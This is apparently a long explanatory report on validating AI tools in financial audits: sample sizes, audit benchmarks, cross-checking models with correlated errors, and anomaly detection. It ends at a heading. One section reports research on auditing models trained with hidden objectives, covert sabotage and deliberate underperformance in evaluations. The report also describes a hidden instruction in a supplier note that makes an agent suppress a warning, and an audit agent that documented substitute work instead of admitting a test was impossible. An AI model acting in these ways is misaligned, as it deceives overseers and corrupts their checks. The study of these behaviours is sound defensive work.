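| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the tool handles 59 cases without a failure, the result supports the claim that it fails on fewer than 5% of cases. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1% takes 299 cases without a failure. With more than about 30 cases, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate. A bound ten times lower therefore needs about ten times as many cases.

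The 95% describes the test method. A tool that fails on 5% or more of cases has less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 59 random cases without a failure. This does not mean that a tool with a clean result has a 95% probability of failing on fewer than 5% of cases, because that probability also depends on how good the tool seemed before the test.

If the tool fails one case, the testers need 93 cases in total, with no other failures, to support "below 5%". If they repair the fault, they can't count the 58 successes towards a clean result, because the repaired tool may fail on cases that it used to get right.

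Every case used to bound the miss rate must contain a real error. Only 2% of the contracts in the worked example are wrong, so a random sample of 59 would contain about one. Auditors would have to read about 2,950 contracts to collect 59 wrong ones, which would take 1,475 hours at half an hour each. Seeding faults takes much less time, but seeded faults are not a random sample of real errors, which the calculation requires.

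### What hand-picked cases can show

Suppose 180 of the 200 wrong contracts in the worked example have the troublesome terms in one place, and the other 20 have them split across several documents. The tool does well on the 180 and badly on the 20.

| Where the terms are | Wrong contracts | Miss rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one place | 180 | 5% | 9 |
| Split across documents | 20 | 55% | 11 |
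| All | 200 | 10% | 20 |

A test set with equal numbers of simple and split contracts would show a miss rate of about 30%. One with only simple contracts would show about 5%, and one with only split contracts about 55%. The true rate on this client's contracts is 10%. None of these tests would show that rate, even though nothing is wrong with them, because the result depends on the mix of contracts the testers chose.

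For the same reason, a clean result on 59 hand-picked cases does not support the "below 5%" bound for live work. If the testers instead produce the altered contracts at random from a fixed recipe, the bound applies, but only to contracts that the recipe would produce. Testing more cases from the same recipe won't show how closely their errors resemble those in a real company's contracts, which remains a matter of judgement.

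Failures in a stress test are easier to interpret than successes. One missed refund clause proves that the tool can miss clauses of that kind. Given a 55% miss rate on split terms, the firm could have auditors read every contract that comes with amendments or side letters, or tell the tool to escalate those contracts. In the example, either step would address 11 of the 20 misses. A random sample of the unflagged contracts would probably never have shown what those 11 had in common.

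### Benchmarks of audit and accounting tasks

Public benchmarks test many models on the same tasks. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could identify errors in financial statements when given the company's past transactions, but were weaker at explaining the errors and citing the relevant accounting standards. *FinAuditing* (2025) tested models on structured data from real company filings, and they scored much lower. On one task, GPT-4o had a correct item among its first five answers 9.09% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did 11.82% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer benchmarks give a better idea of current tools.

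*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to everyday audit work. The researchers generated records for six fictional companies in manufacturing and staffing services, with an average of 179 files per audit. To make the figures realistic, they used statistics from past audits, with random noise added to protect client confidentiality. In 45 of the tasks, an AI agent receives the files and a blank workpaper, the spreadsheet in which auditors document their tests and conclusions. The agent must find the evidence, carry out the procedures and fill in the workpaper, work that firms normally give to junior staff.

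Each workpaper is marked on about ten points, and the agent passes only if it gets all of them right. Eleven models attempted every task eight times.

| Model | Points correct | Attempts with every point correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.84% | 69.17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.81% | 65.83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.12% | 47.22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.95% | 43.61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.88% | 27.50% |

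The two columns differ so much because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each point right 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get ten in a row right only about two thirds of the time. A workpaper that passes may still contain errors, since the marking covers only some of its contents.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44%). If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, it would have done so on only about 5% of them. Instead, the failures were concentrated in the other 25 tasks, where it passed 89 of 200 attempts. The zero-failure bound assumes independent cases, and eight attempts at one workpaper are not independent. A firm that ran its contract tool 59 times on the same contract would learn very little about how the tool handles other contracts.

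When auditors examined the failed workpapers, they found that some agents had looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that the information didn't exist. Others had relied on a report prepared by the client when a bank statement was available. A third group tended not to leave anything open. In one case, the procedure called for transactions after the year end, which nobody had provided. The agent documented work on the current year's transactions instead of noting that it couldn't do the test. Ambiguous cases in a stress test are meant to expose agents that, like this one, give an answer when they should refer the matter to a person.

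The agents typically took seven to 12 minutes, while the project's auditors estimated that the same tasks would take them two to 12 hours. The comparison excludes time for senior review and corrections. Huang, Babu and colleagues, who did the work at the company Modus Audit, conclude that agents can help prepare workpapers but professionals still need to review them.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) used seeded faults more directly. The benchmark takes figures from the annual filings of 43 large US companies and changes one number at a time, by between 0.5% and 20%. The model must classify each set of statements as consistent or inconsistent. The main comparison used 62 altered sets of statements and 43 unaltered ones.

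Nine of the 14 models that completed the test flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements as wrong, and seven of them flagged every one. Those seven also flagged all 62 planted errors, so a test set needs sound statements to reveal false alarms. Their arithmetic was usually correct. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the simplified statements left out. The prompt listed subtotals to check, which may have encouraged this mistake, so another prompt might produce fewer false alarms.

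One model, Claude Sonnet 4, found all 62 planted errors and raised no false alarms. Panda then noticed that some of the errors were conspicuous. Changing $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million, whose decimals stand out in a statement that reports whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers and ran the test again, the model found 49 of the 62 errors (79.0%). This was in effect a paired-input test, and it showed that the model had sometimes been reacting to the format of the numbers rather than to the accounts.

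Panda also tried a conventional program that checks 15 fixed accounting relationships. At its strictest setting, it found 52.8% of the planted errors in the full benchmark and raised no false alarms. Whether it caught an error depended on which number Panda had changed, and hardly at all on the size of the change. It missed a 20% error in a line it didn't check but caught a 0.5% error in a line it did. Testers who vary only the size of their seeded faults could easily miss this weakness.

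Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but this result is also uncertain because it covers only 43 clean statements. Panda puts the upper limit on the model's false-alarm rate at 8.2%, which is higher than the 6.7% from the formula above because Panda uses a more cautious type of interval. At 8.2%, the contract tool would raise about 800 false alarms among the 9,800 sound contracts.

### Agents that audit AI models

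Researchers who study AI audits of AI models go further with seeded faults than financial auditors do. They train a model to have a hidden flaw and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it.

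People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The first investigated the same model as the human teams and found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick to its early ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

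The second agent designed tests for a behaviour that the researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced to decide which ones mattered.

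Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and planted each one using two training methods. They then used two further methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

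The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. Its best result was 58.0%, with a tool in which a second model wrote many varied document openings and the target model continued them. Outside a conversational format, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide from users.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. In ordinary conversation, the agent detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the models had been trained. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the researchers had tested only the easiest group, they would have greatly overestimated how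 useful several of their tools were.

Extra information sometimes made the agent worse. When it could read summaries of conversations collected by another auditing program, it detected the habit of agreeing with mistakes far more often (41 of 64 attempts), but its success with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. It had started to follow up on the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

Every model in AuditBench has something wrong with it, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the test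 covered only five models. Even if those models had been drawn at random, catching three out of three would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing two out of two with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

### Whether the results carry over to real audits

The argument for relying on stress tests is that a tool that handles difficult cases in testing will also handle them in a real audit. In the FRC's contract illustration, the firm treats performance in testing as a "good proxy" for performance in use because nobody corrects the tool's classifications, so their quality depends on the tool alone in both settings. This removes one difference between the test and the audit, but several others remain.

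The test cases may not resemble the real ones. A firm usually tests a tool centrally, on contracts from many sectors, and then uses it on one client at a time. If half of another client's wrong contracts had their terms split across documents, the tool in the example would miss 30% of them instead of 10%. The firm in the illustration gives its teams criteria for when to use the tool, which should exclude the least suitable clients. An audit team could also plant a few dozen faults in copies of the client's contracts before relying on the tool's scores. The team would still learn little about fraud, because testers who plant a clause usually leave the rest of the file intact, while managers who hide a side letter are trying to mislead the auditor.

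Artificial cases can be easier than real ones in other ways. Huang, Babu and colleagues limited the errors and ambiguities in their fictional companies' records, and their agents never had to go back to a client for a missing document. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Anthropic's researchers tested their investigator on the same hidden-objective game they had used to develop it, so its score there may be too high. A low score on artificial cases is therefore stronger evidence than a high one.

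Testers may also be wrong about the right answer. Panda excluded 119 of the 1,942 planted errors in the full benchmark because they were in numbers missing from the statements shown to the model, so nobody could have detected them. For *FinancialAuditBench*, a licensed accountant completed or reviewed every reference workpaper and a senior auditor settled disagreements, but the researchers don't report how often the accountants disagreed. In AuditBench, the target models may have faults from their original training, and an agent gets no credit for finding one.

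Errors in benchmarks are common enough that researchers have started to automate the search for them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that compares a task's instructions, model solution, marking program and technical set-up, and refers any contradictions to experts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses an AI agent to judge whether a failure, or even a pass, came from a fault in the task. An audit firm can do the same on a small scale by having someone reread the contract whenever its AI tool gives an unexpected answer, before concluding that the tool is wrong.

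The version the firm tested may not be the one its auditors use, because suppliers update their models and firms change prompts and settings. In Panda's results, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 unaltered statements, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same checklist, flagged all of them. A firm that tested the older model and then accepted the upgrade would have ended up with a tool that flagged everything. The FRC expects firms to control such updates, and a firm may recertify a tool after a significant one.

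Finally, a model may behave differently when tested. Researchers have already produced models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. In one experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only talk to such models failed to identify them.

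## Cross-checking outputs between models

A firm can look for an AI tool's mistakes during an audit by giving the same work to a second system and comparing the results. Stress tests usually end before the audit begins, so they can't reveal mistakes the tool makes later on the client's own contracts. If one model clears a contract and another flags it, an auditor knows to read it. Running a second model costs little compared with an auditor's time, and it can cover the thousands of contracts that nobody reads.

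### Four designs

The simplest design runs one model several times on the same task. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so repetition exposes the ones that depend on chance. If the tool flags a contract in three runs out of five, its judgement of that contract is unstable and a person should look at it. Repetition does little to expose systematic errors. A model that doesn't recognise a refund right called "credit for unused services" will probably miss it every time. Repeated attempts in *FinancialAuditBench* showed this pattern, with failures concentrated in certain tasks.

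In another design, one model criticises another's work. The FRC considers this useful even when the same model does both jobs, because the firm can give the critic different priorities from the writer. The system can use the criticism to improve the output, to accept or reject it, or to send it to a person. The critic needs access to all the contracts, because neither it nor a human reviewer could find the 20 that the tool missed by checking only the 670 it flagged.

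Models from different developers can also do the same task without access to each other's answers. The FRC's reason for using different models is that their capabilities and biases differ.

A conventional program can recompute a result using fixed rules. Suppose a company charges $36,000 for a service it provides evenly over three years. The program divides the fee by three and flags the contract if the company recorded anything other than $12,000 in revenue for a full year.

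| Design | What differs between the checks | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| One model, several runs | Chance variation in the answers | Model, prompt and documents |
| One model criticises another | Task and prompt | Documents, and sometimes the model |
| Models from different developers | Model | Prompt, documents and probably some training data |
| Recomputation by fixed rules | Method | Source data, and people's understanding of the task |

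### The argument for a second model

The argument for cross-checking is that different models miss different errors, so a second model will catch most of what the first one missed. Suppose a second model is as accurate as the tool in the 10,000-contract example, and auditors test every contract that either model flags. Each model misses 10% of the 200 wrong contracts, or 20. If their misses are unrelated, both models will miss 1% of the wrong contracts, or two on average. A third such model would reduce the average to 0.2. On this reasoning, a firm could make the miss rate as low as it liked by adding models of ordinary quality.

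The case for cross-checking depends on the models erring independently, so that if the first model misses a contract, the second is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Their errors may not be independent if the models share something faulty, such as a prompt, or if some contracts are hard for any reader.

Let pA and pB be the two models' miss rates, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses. To derive the rate at which both miss, record a 1 each time a model misses a wrong contract and a 0 each time it catches one. The covariance of the two records is the rate at which both models miss minus the rate that independence would give, pApB. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A record of ones and zeros has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives

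P(both miss) = pApB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

If two models each miss 10% of errors, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Out of 200 errors, both models would miss two on average if ρ = 0 and 20 if ρ = 1. When ρ = 1, they miss the same errors, so the second model catches none that the first missed.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this formula in a proposal for grading an auditor's independence. It takes the correlation ρ to be about 0.44 for models from different developers, based on an experiment with nine language models. Its assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.9 for two systems built on the same family of models.

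### Either model or both

Auditors can test every contract that either model flags, or only those that both flag. One model alone produces 20 misses and 490 false alarms. The table shows the results for two models, assuming that their false alarms are as strongly correlated as their misses.

| Auditors test a contract if | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.44 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model flags it | 2 misses, 956 false alarms | 10 misses, 751 false alarms | 18 misses, 537 false alarms |
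| Both models flag it | 38 misses, 25 false alarms | 30 misses, 229 false alarms | 22 misses, 443 false alarms |

If both models must flag a contract, an error is missed whenever either model misses it. Independent models therefore leave 38 misses, nearly twice as many as one model alone, but almost no false alarms. This rule suits work where false alarms are a serious problem and misses are not. In an audit, a miss is usually the worse mistake, so it is better to test every contract that either model flags.

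The either-flags rule gives auditors more to read. At half an hour per contract, they would need 577 hours to read the 1,154 contracts that two independent models would flag, compared with 335 hours for the 670 that one model would flag. Whatever the correlation between the models, each additional error found brings about 26 additional false alarms, so auditors spend about 13 hours on it. Reading unflagged contracts at random would be far less efficient, uncovering one error in about 467 contracts. A firm should also consider lowering the first model's flagging threshold, which may find the same errors with less reading.

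With three models, auditors could follow the majority. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote would leave about six misses and 71 false alarms, fewer of each than a single model would. With a correlation of 0.44, however, it would leave between 11 and 17 misses, depending on how the three models' errors overlap.

### Common-cause failure

Two checks can fail together because they share a component, a source of data or an instruction, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose six of the tool's 20 misses are contracts with refund terms in footnotes, and the program that extracts the text drops footnotes. A second model that reads the same extracted text will miss all six, and so would ten such models. Even if the two models' other misses are independent, about seven errors escape both, compared with two if all their misses were independent. This corresponds to a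 correlation of about 0.28 between the models' misses.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report a real case in which cross-checking between models could have missed a fault. A company that verifies online records collected data from 3,413 public addresses. For 74 of them, it received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read, so those records were probably incomplete. Any number of models could have examined those records and agreed about their contents without seeing the end of the data.

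A wrong instruction has a similar effect. If the firm's prompt instructs every model to ignore refund rights that expire within a year, they will all clear contracts that give customers 11 months to claim a refund. The outdated memo in one of the FRC's examples could also mislead two models if the auditor uploaded it to both.

A forged contract is even harder to catch, because careful reading doesn't help. If managers delete a refund clause from the copy they give the auditors, every model can read that copy correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the revenue.

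The problem also arises when one AI system audits another. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a purchasing agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery records. Internal auditors check it with a second agent that uses the same model family and software connections. A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the purchasing agent suppress a warning. The second agent reads the same note and may well follow the instruction too.

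In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, a same-family agent catches only about 10% of the faults that the first agent missed, compared with 51% for an agent with a different developer and separate tools. They chose the values behind these figures, including an assumption that 90% of a same-family agent's misses have a common cause, and they caution against treating the results as expected detection rates for any real system.

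### What happened when people wrote the same program 27 times

Long before language models, software engineers built some safety systems with several separately written versions of a program, on the theory that different programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this theory directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

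Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

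Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. This actually happened 1,255 times. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. In one case, students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles, which made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The second program failed only on inputs where the first also failed, so comparing the two would have exposed none of its 37 failures.

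In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The students had no code in common, and Knight and Leveson did not attribute the faults to the specification, which they had rewritten after other researchers found ambiguities in an earlier version. The more likely explanation is that parts of the problem were hard in ways that led people to similar mistakes. Using models from different developers would not remove that kind of overlap.

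Some supporters of the multi-version approach disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their conclusion to the problem they tested, and claimed only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot establish independence where software must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

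*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five suppliers. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs | Expected shared failures | Actual shared failures |
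|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often overall, but they failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues still found that combining several programs improved reliability on average. A second check can therefore be worth having even if its errors correlate with those of the first, as long as nobody relies on it as much as on an independent check.

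### Language models make many of the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set, which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

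These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They matter most for tasks with many possible answers, such as extracting the date a customer takes control of the goods. Two models that give the same wrong date will appear to confirm each other.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An audit firm therefore can't tell from two models' names how different they are.

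Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as they became more capable. The models in both studies are now old, but this trend gives no reason to expect newer models to make more independent mistakes.

Earlier research had found that models rate their own text more highly, which suggests using a different model as the marker. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Meta model's, although the Meta model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

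Part of the reason is that a critic will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. In the contract example, a critic that also treats a discount as having no effect on this year's revenue will approve the first model's wrong conclusion. The auditor then becomes more confident without any new evidence.

### Nine models that counted as two

A further formula expresses how much a panel of correlated reviewers is worth. For *n* reviewers with the same accuracy and the same correlation between each pair, the effective number of independent reviewers is

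n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose each of *n* reviewers marks a contract one or zero, with probability p of marking it one. If the reviewers are independent, the variance of their average mark is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of reviewers has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. Their average then varies as much as the average of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.44, two models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

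*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the effective number of independent models was about 2.2.

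A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

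People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7. The result also held when the models chose the better of two answers to a question, where the correlation was 0.44. Neither task closely resembles contract review, and the models are no longer current, so 0.44 is a plausible value for a firm to plan with until it has measured its own.

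The effective number also doesn't determine how many errors a large panel would miss if auditors tested every contract that any model flagged. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for a correlation of about 0.44. If the models share a blind spot, about nine of the 200 errors in the contract example would escape all nine models. If the contracts instead vary gradually in difficulty, only about two would. Tests on pairs of models can't distinguish these cases, so a firm planning to use a larger panel needs to test at least three models together.

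### What agreement and disagreement are worth

A reviewer who receives two models' verdicts needs to know how likely a contract is to be wrong in each case. The contract example gives these figures.

| Verdict | Wrong contracts if ρ = 0 | Wrong contracts if ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flag it | 162 of 187 (87%) | 170 of 399 (43%) |
| Only one flags it | 36 of 967 (3.7%) | 20 of 542 (3.7%) |
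| Neither flags it | 2 of 8,846 (0.02%) | 10 of 9,059 (0.11%) |

In this example, correlation makes disagreement less common but doesn't change its value. In both columns, a contract the models disagree on has a 3.7% chance of being wrong, nearly twice the average for all 10,000. Agreement loses value because correlation reduces the chance that a contract is wrong when both models flag it, from 87% to 43%. When neither flags it, the contract is about five times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the models were independent.

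Kohli's panel shows the same weakness. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models. An auditor who stopped checking whenever all nine agreed would have accepted those errors. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model dissented.

Disagreement between models is most useful when the system reports it to a person. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus control system in which two programs move the wing flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew relies on backup procedures. The designers didn't need to know which program was right. Similarly, an audit tool can send an auditor every contract the models disagree on, along with the passages each model relied on.

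When models disagree, a majority vote can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. A person reviewing the disagreements could have recovered some of the right answers, but only with enough legal knowledge to recognise them.

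When every model gives the same answer and a person disagrees, the person is sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined how 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. An auditor who disagrees with every model should therefore reread the contract before overruling them.

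### Reducing the overlap

Supporters of cross-checking can reply that firms have some control over how correlated the checks are. They can use models from different developers, obtain the data by separate routes and add rule-based checks. Each measure removes something the checks would otherwise share, but some help more than others.

Pairing models from different developers is easy, but the measured benefit is small. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that up to 46% of the misses in a panel of this kind could have a common cause. They compare this with the 0.5% to 5% expected for electronic systems of diverse design under an engineering safety standard.

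A firm does better to measure the overlap itself, by running both models on the seeded faults from its stress test and counting how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 10 of 100 faults, and five of those are the same, the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44. A test of this size gives only a rough answer, because five joint misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, which ranges from weak correlation to complete overlap. Real errors may also overlap more or less than planted ones.

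A less accurate second model is sometimes the better choice. Suppose one candidate misses 10% of errors and its misses have a correlation of 0.44 with the first model's, while another misses 15% with a correlation of 0.1. Adding the more accurate candidate leaves 10 of the 200 errors undetected, but adding the other leaves about five, because it tends to miss errors in different contracts from the first model. Since accurate models tend to share more errors, a firm that buys the two highest-scoring models may get less protection than it expects.

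Giving models the data by separate routes addresses faults that changing the model cannot fix. One model could read text extracted from the contract file while another reads images of the pages, so a footnote missing from the extracted text would affect only the first. The firm could also have two people write the prompts separately, although both might misunderstand an accounting rule in the same way, as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in geometry.

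Of the possible checkers, a program with fixed rules works least like a language model. A program that divides $36,000 by three isn't affected by a persuasive but wrong argument for recording the whole amount in the first year. But if a language model misreads the contract's length as one year and passes that to the program, the program will confirm the error. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that whoever writes the rules may also share a misunderstanding with whoever set up the AI tool. A program also checks only what its rules cover, as the one in *FinVerBench* showed.

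Cross-checking outputs between models would not expose a forged contract if every model worked from the forged copy. To detect the forgery, auditors need evidence that the company's managers don't control, such as the customer's confirmation of the terms, sent directly to the audit firm.

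## Anomaly detection and the choice of threshold

Auditors can't confirm every transaction with an outsider, so they need a way to choose which ones to investigate. An anomaly detector scores each item by how unusual it is compared with the rest, and people check the items that score above a threshold. The threshold deserves as much thought as the detector, because it determines how many items auditors have to check and how many errors they miss.

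### Watching the accounts and watching the tool

In financial audits, detectors mostly examine journal entries, the records of individual transactions in a company's ledger. An entry shows the accounts affected, the amount, the date and the person who posted it. International standards require auditors to test these entries, and one company can post hundreds of thousands a year.

A firm can also look for unusual behaviour in its AI tool. A sudden change in the tool's output may indicate a fault, although it often has a harmless cause.

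| Change in the contract tool's output | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It flags 2% of contracts instead of 6.7% | The text extractor has started to drop footnotes | The client has adopted a simpler standard contract |
| Its stated confidence rises after an update | The new model is more confident but no more accurate | The new model reads contracts better |
| It cites fewer passages per contract | Some pages are missing from the index | The contracts are shorter |
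| It stops escalating doubtful clauses | Someone has changed the prompt | The clauses are clearer |

To tell a real change from chance, a firm needs to know how much variation is normal. The tool in the worked example flags 6.7% of contracts, so it should flag about 34 in a batch of 500 similar ones. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.067 × 0.933), or about 5.6. The number of flags would rarely fall below 17 or rise above 50 by chance alone, so a batch with ten flags needs an explanation.

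The flag rate is a poor measure of misses, however. If the tool's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, it would catch 160 of the 200 wrong contracts instead of 180, and its flags would fall from 670 to 650. Chance variation could easily hide a change of that size. A firm would notice the problem sooner by rerunning the tool every month on the same 100 contracts with seeded faults, where the misses would rise from about 10 to about 20.

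The FRC suggests that firms monitor a tool's patterns of failure, its unexpected behaviour, and the quality and consistency of its outputs. In 2025, only one of the six large firms that the regulator reviewed had defined performance indicators for its tools' effect on audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*. The others counted how often staff used the tools. The review left out generative AI, and firms may have improved their monitoring since.

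### How an autoencoder scores a journal entry

Auditors have traditionally searched ledgers with fixed rules, such as "list every entry posted at a weekend". These rules find only what their authors thought of. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary entries, so that entries it reproduces badly stand out. Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, applied the method to two real company ledgers. It works in five steps:

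1. The software turns each entry into a row of ones and zeros, with a column for every value that a field can take. An entry in the wages account has a one in the "wages" column and a zero in the column for every other account. In one of the ledgers, six fields became 401 columns.
2. The first half of the network compresses those 401 numbers into three, and the second half expands the three back into 401.
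3. Training adjusts the network until its output matches its input as closely as possible across the whole ledger. Three numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on common patterns.
4. The software measures how badly the network reproduced each entry.
5. It flags the entries whose score exceeds a threshold.

A simple measure for the fourth step is the average squared difference between the original values *x* and the reconstructed values *x̂* over *k* columns:

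E = (1/k) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Suppose that in a small four-column ledger, the payroll clerk normally posts wages and the sales manager posts travel costs. The unusual entry is one where the sales manager posts wages.

| Entry | Wages | Travel | Payroll clerk | Sales manager | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reconstruction | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unusual entry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
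| Reconstruction | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.325 |

The second entry has an error more than 30 times as large. The wages account and the sales manager each appear often in the ledger, but rarely together. Schreyer and colleagues call such a rare combination a local anomaly, and a rare individual value, such as an account that nobody normally uses, a global one. Their full score also includes how common each value is. The method is attractive to auditors because it doesn't need entries labelled as right or wrong, which they seldom have.

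### What detectors find in ledgers

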